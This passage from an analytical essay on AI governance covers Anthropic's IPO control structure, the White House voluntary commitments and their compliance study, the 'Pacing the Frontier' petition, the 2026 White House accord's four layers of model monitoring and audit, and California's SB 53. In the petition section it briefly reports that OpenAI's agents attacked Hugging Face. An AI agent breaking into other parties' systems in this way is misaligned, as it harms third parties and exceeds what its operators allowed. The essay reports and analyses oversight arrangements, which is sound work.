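The founders have the formal power to win this dispute, but they also need investors' money. Zinner reports that Anthropic has about $900 billion in contractual commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) counted another $131 billion already on hand. Together, these sums would cover the first year's commitments more than three times over, but only a little over a quarter of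 the total. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or more investors, any of whom could hold back if they thought Anthropic was moving too slowly.

Some suppliers can apply this pressure through contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A company that must reach a sales figure to receive its next payment has a reason to release a model on time. The Broadcom notes cover rent on chips, and their interest compounds instead of falling due in cash. If Anthropic used the full $42 billion, the interest would be about $3.8 billion in the first year, whether or not the company released anything.

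The share sale relieved a little of this pressure. Google's $10 billion purchase and AMD's $2.5 billion purchase replaced the same amounts of conditional financing, so Anthropic now has that money without having to meet the conditions. Zinner also points out that suppliers' contractual rights aren't evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

### If the founders and the trustees disagree

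In another case, the founders want to release a model that the trustees think is too dangerous. The trustees can't forbid the release themselves, but if all four directors they elect vote against it, the founders' side loses four to three. The founders' 50.1% doesn't help, because it can't be used to elect or remove those four directors.

The trust faces an extra check on one of the four seats. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report on the October filing, says the board's nominating committee can object when the trust fills that seat or removes its director without alleging misconduct. If the committee objects, employees vote on the matter. The final prospectus kept an extra approval requirement for one seat.

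The founders need the vote of only one of the trust's directors for a majority. If the designated director sides with them and the trust tries to replace that director, the committee can send the removal to the staff. If the staff refuse, the founders keep their fourth vote. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. Judging only by the terms for the designated seat, the employees seem better able to block the trustees' choice than to make their own, but blocking a removal could be enough to preserve the founders' majority.

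The employees' vote formalizes the kind of staff revolt that brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI. It lets Anthropic's staff settle at least one kind of dispute without threatening to leave, which is probably better for everyone. It also gives the deciding vote to people who own shares, although the trust's main attraction was that its members don't. Employees who joined to prevent a catastrophe might back the trustees anyway, but if the model in question were worth tens of billions of dollars, they would have to vote against their own financial interests.

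Vacancies can also weaken the trust. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by late October. That left three directors whom the trust had elected and three whom it hadn't. Under the charter that loops examined, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks a tie unless he has a conflict of interest. So for about five months he could have decided an evenly split vote, even though the trustees had the right to a majority of the board and only needed to fill the seat to get it.

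Earlier reports said the founders would need 85% of voting power to get rid of the trust. But in the charter just before the offering, loops found no provision that let other stockholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of stock. Any way around the trustees would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published at that point.

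If the old 85% threshold applied to today's general vote, the founders' shares would supply 50.1 percentage points, and they would need about 70% of the Class A votes to make up the rest. That would be difficult, but a large and popular group of founders might manage it. Outside investors couldn't reach even half without the founders, so any attempt to abolish the trust that depends on the general vote would need the founders' support, whatever the exact rule.

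The trust can also work against caution. If the founders wanted a long pause and the trustees thought it would ruin the company for no benefit, the same four votes could defeat the pause.

### If the founders fall out with one another

OpenAI's founders fought over control after about two years. Anthropic's seven founders have gone longer without such a fight, but their 50.1% voting share depends on their continuing to agree. Under the October filing, a majority of the founders still in the group decides how to vote the share. Four of the seven can therefore control all of it, leaving the other three with only their ordinary stock.

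If one founder left and the others split three against three, the founders' share would vote in the same proportions as the Class A shares. If 60% of Class A votes favoured a proposal, the founders' share would also split 60 to 40, and the proposal would pass. Investors who could never outvote united founders would therefore win if the founders were evenly divided.

The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the group for 90 days. If only three were left, two of them, possibly the Amodei siblings, would make a majority and could elect three of the seven directors and decide every general vote.

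When the founders' share ends, the trust will remain because its own share has no expiry date. The trustees would still elect four directors, but Class A holders would elect the other three and decide everything else that stockholders vote on. Amazon's and Google's stock would also matter more, since Class N shares generally become voting shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that stage.

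### Protection from whom?

The case for the founders' share is that Anthropic's mission will sometimes cost money, and ordinary stockholders have no duty to accept the loss. For example, Amodei announced the six-week training delay less than two weeks after the offering closed, and no group of investors could have voted him out over it.

Founder control is also common. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of stock, according to figures from finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. These results suggest that investors needn't lose by giving founders control, although founders with the most promising companies may find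 it easier to insist on it. The returns don't measure whether the founders kept their promises.

Protection from investors helps the mission only while the founders want to serve it, and the seven founders' company dropped the pause pledge before any public investor had a vote. The trust is supposed to protect the mission if the founders stop serving it, so the choice of trustees matters.

Anthropic describes the four trustees as people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety. Paul Christiano, who is known mainly for that work, was among the first trustees in 2023, but he left the following year and now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That may be enough for choosing directors, which depends more on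 independence and good judgement than on technical knowledge. But trustees who have to approve a difficult Risk Report need to recognise a bad argument about a model's behaviour. They can ask for outside reviews, but they have to recognise when they need one.

### What Anthropic told investors about slowing down

Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing gives reason to doubt that these protections will lead to restraint. Anthropic was willing to bring in embedded evaluators on its own, but treated its other proposals for pacing AI development as steps for the whole industry. Its business plan depends on "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems do more and more of the work of improving AI, and it told investors it would lose to rivals if it failed at this. Mowshowitz also thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

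Five weeks later Anthropic announced the training delay, so it was prepared to slow down alone for at least a short time. The filing still matters because it shaped what investors expected when they bought shares. A company that had plainly told investors to expect long and expensive pauses would find it easier to defend one later.

### Shares, pledges and the people who hold them

Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that equity, which would leave about $4 billion. The pledge reduces how much a founder personally loses when the share price falls, but the founder still has a reason to care about the price. If a delay cut the price by 10%, a founder would lose $400 million and the causes the founder supports would lose $1.6 billion. A founder who expects those donations to save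 lives could care more about the lost donations than the personal loss.

Founders can also give away shares without giving up power. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could part with 98% of their stock and still have a say in the founders' share. Rijo found that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund received 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company and worth roughly $70 billion at the offering price. The fund gains when Anthropic grows, but it has little formal power over how the company grows because these shares carry no general vote.

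The listing can make staff either less or more willing to side with the trustees. They can see every day how a safety decision affects their savings. But once they are free to sell on the open market, they no longer depend on tender offers, and those who have sold most of their stock have less to lose by supporting the trustees.

### Older companies with protected missions

Denmark has much longer experience of this problem, as foundations there control several large companies, including Carlsberg and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, a 2018 paper by Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and three colleagues, found that foundation-owned Danish companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than others. An earlier study of companies listed in Copenhagen, by Thomsen and Caspar Rose, found that foundation ownership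 did not worsen financial performance.

This is good evidence that a company can live for decades without owners who demand the highest possible return, but weaker evidence about safety promises. Founders tend to leave successful companies to foundations, which could explain part of the difference. Many of these foundations also exist partly to keep the company going, whereas keeping a promise to pause may require putting the company at risk. And a foundation can be as impatient as a fund manager when the business is struggling. In 2025, Novo Nordisk's foundation used its control to replace the chair and most of the independent directors after a dispute over how quickly to renew the board.

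Ben & Jerry's is closer to a case in which a mission harmed its owner. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories. Several American states responded by selling almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in Unilever, according to Fortune (2026). Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, called the arrangement ill-considered. He told the magazine that the directors could do as they liked, whatever the damage to Unilever, and "couldn’t easily be removed".

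The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's were hard to dismiss, but its owner, Unilever, controlled the assets. In 2022 Unilever bypassed them by selling the Israeli business to the local licensee, who kept selling in the occupied Palestinian territories. The board sued, and the two sides settled that year. In late 2025 the brand's next parent, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, introduced term limits that made the board's long-serving chair ineligible.

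Anthropic's trustees are in a stronger position in one respect, because they choose their own successors and elect a majority of the main board rather than a separate mission board. But they have never publicly used that majority to block something the founders wanted, so nobody knows yet whether the founders would accept such a decision or appeal to the staff.

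## Do joint promises hold among companies and campaigners who want different things?

A trust or a founders' share can restrain only the company that adopts it. Developers often say they would be more careful if their rivals were too, which is a good reason to make promises together. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made the same eight promises to the White House, and researchers later checked what each had done to keep them.

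### Eight promises to the White House

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test models before release, partly with independent experts, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights, publish what their models can and can't do, and study the risks to society. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes the pledges as a bridge to government action.

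Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured compliance in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by turning the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their co-authors. A company got a point only if its documents showed that it had done what it promised.

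The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores varied even more from promise to promise:

| Promise, or part of one | Average score | What lies behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 100% | Such reports also advertise the product |
| Label AI-made sound and images | 92% | Eight companies made no such models and got the points automatically |
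| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Guard model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |
| Share non-public information with the government | 12.5% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a suitable agreement with a US agency |

Wang and colleagues also give an average score of 22.9% for guarding model weights, but that can't be right. They report that eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five got full marks, so the average could not exceed 21%.

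A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promises. Most of the promises didn't require publication, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. A high score can also overstate how well a company is doing. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

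The study provides little evidence about motives. Companies did best where a promise suited their business, as one would expect if self-interest mattered, but a sincere company would also publish its models' abilities. The scores also don't measure what a company gave up to keep a promise. OpenAI ranked first in a period when it closed its superalignment team, though it didn't get the point for empowering its trust and safety staff.

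The scores also cannot show that signing changed any company's behaviour. The July 2023 signers averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the promises better. To test whether signing had an effect, researchers would have to compare signers' behaviour before and after they signed, and also with that of companies that never signed.

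### Promising to slow down if others do

A company can test its models whatever its rivals do. Slowing down is harder, because a company that does it alone may fall behind its rivals. It can instead promise to slow down only if the others do. Whether such a promise holds depends partly on what the companies want.

Suppose two companies each choose to slow down or to race. Each gets 3 units if both slow down, 1 if both race, and 0 if it slows down alone. A company that races while the other slows down gets 4 if it mainly wants to win, but only 2 if it mainly fears a catastrophe, because winning doesn't make up for the extra danger.

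Let p be the chance that the rival slows down. Slowing down is then worth 3p to either company. Racing is worth 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1 to the fearful company, so it will slow down if p is above one half. Racing is worth 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1 to the ambitious company, which is always 1 more than slowing down. It will race even if it is certain its rival will slow down, unless it expects to lose more than 1 unit in penalties.

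Fearful companies mainly need a way to check on each other, while ambitious ones also need an outside enforcer. Trust gets harder as the number of companies grows. For example, a fearful company might slow down only if all five of its rivals do. If each rival decides independently, the company must think each one is at least about 87% likely to comply for there to be a 50% chance that all five will.

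Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses the term "prisoner's dilemma" for the ambitious companies' problem, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the leaders of AI companies are as frightened as they say, they have the fearful companies' problem, which is easier to solve.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The petition *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. More than 1,200 signers asked the US government to help develop international tools for slowing AI, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

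The signers included Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. A count that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* found 546 signers from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or about 10%, 3% and 2% of their staff based on LinkedIn employee numbers. Mowshowitz noted that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing. In the copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*, almost a quarter of the early signers withheld their names.

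The signers wrote that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", much as Anthropic had argued when it dropped its pause pledge. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the labs wanted a neutral, government-backed way to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. Geoff Penington, a signer from OpenAI, added that coordination raises antitrust problems because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

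OpenAI had already paused some training after the attack, and Anthropic delayed its next model that autumn, so a company can slow down alone for weeks. The signers' claim is more plausible for a slowdown of many months, which no leading lab has tried.

Seventy early signers left public comments, and some of them wanted very different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that people must coordinate to slow. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, wanted the option of an indefinite ban. Their colleague who writes as viemccoy opposed stopping, looked forward to many artificial superintelligences, and promised to fight any permanent pause because AI could end death and disease. All three could support preparing a way to slow or stop AI development because they didn't have to agree on when to use it.

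Nate Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superintelligence to kill everyone, objected to this vagueness because readers could take "emerging risks" to mean today's security breaches, while signers might mean human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but thought this was right because it brought in more signers without weakening the request.

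Ambiguity also lets supporters attach their own demands. Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the petition in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026) while calling for mandatory rules on AI, which the petition's text doesn't mention. By September Pachocki had gone further too, writing that no lab could responsibly continue at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

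The petition left the next step to the government, so its signers made no promise they could break. That September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. But President Trump said he hadn't wanted to do anything with China because America was ahead, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

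### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg drafted the accord and circulated it before a lunch at the White House, according to *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026). Representatives of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

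The accord has fewer than 400 words, as AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) notes. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
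3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The original text had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, though there is no deadline for finishing an audit. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The board committee's deadline is softer, since the companies "will aim" to have it meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

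Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no consequences for ignoring it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out. The administration has other ways to hurt a company. Earlier in 2026, export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models, Nolan reports. The administration could use such powers against a company that broke the accord, but it hasn't promised to, and Trump said on the day of the signing that he would never "stifle" the technology.

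The signers and their hosts had different hopes for the agreement. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility. Zuckerberg also called it a start. Someone who wanted strict laws could sign because the text allows for them later, as could someone who hoped to avoid such laws, since the agreement might make them seem unnecessary. Both could sign without changing much, because the companies already took some of these measures. The disagreement will matter if Congress proposes to turn the accord into law.

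### Two camps in the safety movement

Campaigners who want AI to be safe also disagree about whether anyone should race to build superintelligence. In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, argued that the movement had split into two camps. One wants to "race to superintelligence safely" because its members think someone will build it anyway, so their own company or country should do it first. The other wants nobody to race. Tegmark associates the first camp with voluntary commitments and the second with binding standards like those for medicines.

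What people signed gives the division some support. In March 2023 Tegmark's institute published an open letter asking labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it and announced his own AI company, xAI, a few months later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, refused to sign because he thought the request was far too weak. Some researchers on bias and labour objected that the letter distracted from harms AI was already causing. No leading lab announced such a pause.

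Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Amodei all signed, along with some of their critics. TIME reported that no Meta employees had signed, and that the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, had assured people with other worries that societies could manage several risks at once. So many people could sign because the statement didn't require any of them to change their plans.

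The alliance broke when Tegmark's institute asked for a specific rule. Its October 2025 statement called for prohibiting superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. More than 50,000 people endorsed it, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from left and right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Tegmark says he invited the chief executives of all the leading American labs to sign, and none did.

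Tegmark treats support for the prohibition as a test of which camp someone belongs to, but people can refuse to support it without wanting a race. Mowshowitz, for example, wrote that until the Hugging Face attack he had opposed forcing labs to slow down for its own sake, but wanted rules that would halt a lab whose model failed safety tests. Tegmark's link between camps and policies is also loose. Amodei declined to sign the prohibition, but by July 2026 he was calling for mandatory safety testing.

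Another reply came from effective altruists, whom Tegmark's supporters often place in the first camp. In an informal poll of 39 people on one of the movement's forums, 13% wanted nobody to ever build AGI, 26% wanted some kind of immediate pause, and 21% wanted a pause if a particular event occurred or a threshold was reached. Only 5% wanted a safe American lab to speed up. A critic answered that the movement's large donors matter more than its forum users, and a poll of 39 volunteers is too small to settle the question.

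Money connects the two camps. Jaan Tallinn co-founded Tegmark's institute and invested early in DeepMind, as SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) notes. He later led Anthropic's first large funding round. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Donors who fund a cautious lab can gain influence over it, but they also help it compete.

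Safety researchers inside the labs face a similar choice. They can make particular models safer, but critics say this also makes it easier for the companies to continue. A researcher's signature may not show which side they favour. Tegmark says that someone at a top company would have signed the 2025 statement but feared for their career. He suggested that such people make a conditional promise to sign if five or ten colleagues did. *Pacing the Frontier* made signing safer because it allowed anonymous signatures and some of the signers' bosses had also signed.

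The labs' agreement on pacing may break over open-weight models. Four days before the petition appeared, Jensen Huang of Nvidia rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind a letter supporting such models, Axios reports. Willison points out that Anthropic was missing from it. Anthropic said it had never sought a ban on open weights, but Amodei warned that people could use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. If everyone agrees to slow down, a lab can stop training its next model but can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

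### How California got a law

The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists, who wanted less drinking, and bootleggers, who wanted less competition, had both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Supporters of California's SB 53 also had different reasons for backing it, though only some stood to profit.

Scott Wiener, a state senator, had first proposed a stronger bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued a company whose model caused a disaster. Musk supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic won some amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

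Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law a year later with a somewhat different coalition. Two of its sponsors, Encode and the Secure AI Project, wanted protection against severe risks. A third, Economic Security California Action, campaigns against concentrated economic power. The bill also included a plan for a public computing cluster, which appealed to people more worried about who could afford to use AI than about catastrophe.

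Anthropic endorsed the bill, though it would have preferred a federal law. It already published a risk policy, and it argued that without a legal requirement, competition could tempt labs to disclose less. The law works like a conditional promise enforced by the state, in which Anthropic would keep publishing and its rivals would have to publish too. It also suited Anthropic commercially, since rivals that disclosed less would have more work to do to comply.

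The people most worried about catastrophe made the largest concessions. The final law doesn't impose special liability for disasters or require a shutdown mechanism or outside audits, although an earlier draft would have required audits starting in 2030. The law does require companies to publish their risk policies, report serious incidents to the state and protect some whistleblowers. Supporters of a public computing cluster got only a group to plan it.

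Less than a year later, Wiener and four legislators from New York and Illinois decided that laws like theirs were not enough. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they asked the labs to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" and let third parties verify it. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they still wanted stronger laws and presented the framework as an addition to them.

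### Vague promises and narrow ones

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, fit the company making them and allow the public to verify them. Each of these makes a promise easier to enforce but gives more people a reason not to sign. The joint statements and rules since 2023 illustrate the exchange:

| Statement or rule | Who accepted it | What would count as a breach | Who could act on one |
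|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Lab leaders and many of their critics | Nothing definite | Nobody |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Staff at rival labs, with OpenAI's and Anthropic's support | Nothing, since the request is to the government | Nobody |
| Superintelligence prohibition, 2025 | A broad public coalition, but no head of a leading American lab | Building superintelligence before the conditions are met, if it became law | Nobody, unless it became law |
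| Auditor deadline in the accord, 2026 | Six companies | Having no auditor on 1 January 2027 | The White House, if it chose to |
| Publication duty in SB 53, 2025 | A majority in California's legislature, with support from Anthropic and safety groups | Failing to publish a risk policy or to follow it | California, through fines |

Vague statements are still useful. An employee who learns that a thousand colleagues share a worry has less to fear from mentioning it, and a government that wants to negotiate a slowdown knows whom to contact. But it is not yet known whether the signers would stand by these statements if doing so required a sacrifice.

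Outsiders can't check even a precise promise if they can't read it. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (September 2026), from a group of policy advocates, asked Trump to publish a voluntary framework under which the government reviews new models. The process was confidential, so the public couldn't tell whether a company had complied.

Companies can also easily keep a narrow promise without achieving its purpose. By New Year's Day, reporters will be able to ask each of the accord's six companies for the name of its auditor. The answer will show whether the company met the deadline, but not whether the auditor can speak freely to staff, see unreleased models or publish a damaging finding. Under the accord, the auditor reports to the company's board, so the public may never learn what the auditor found.
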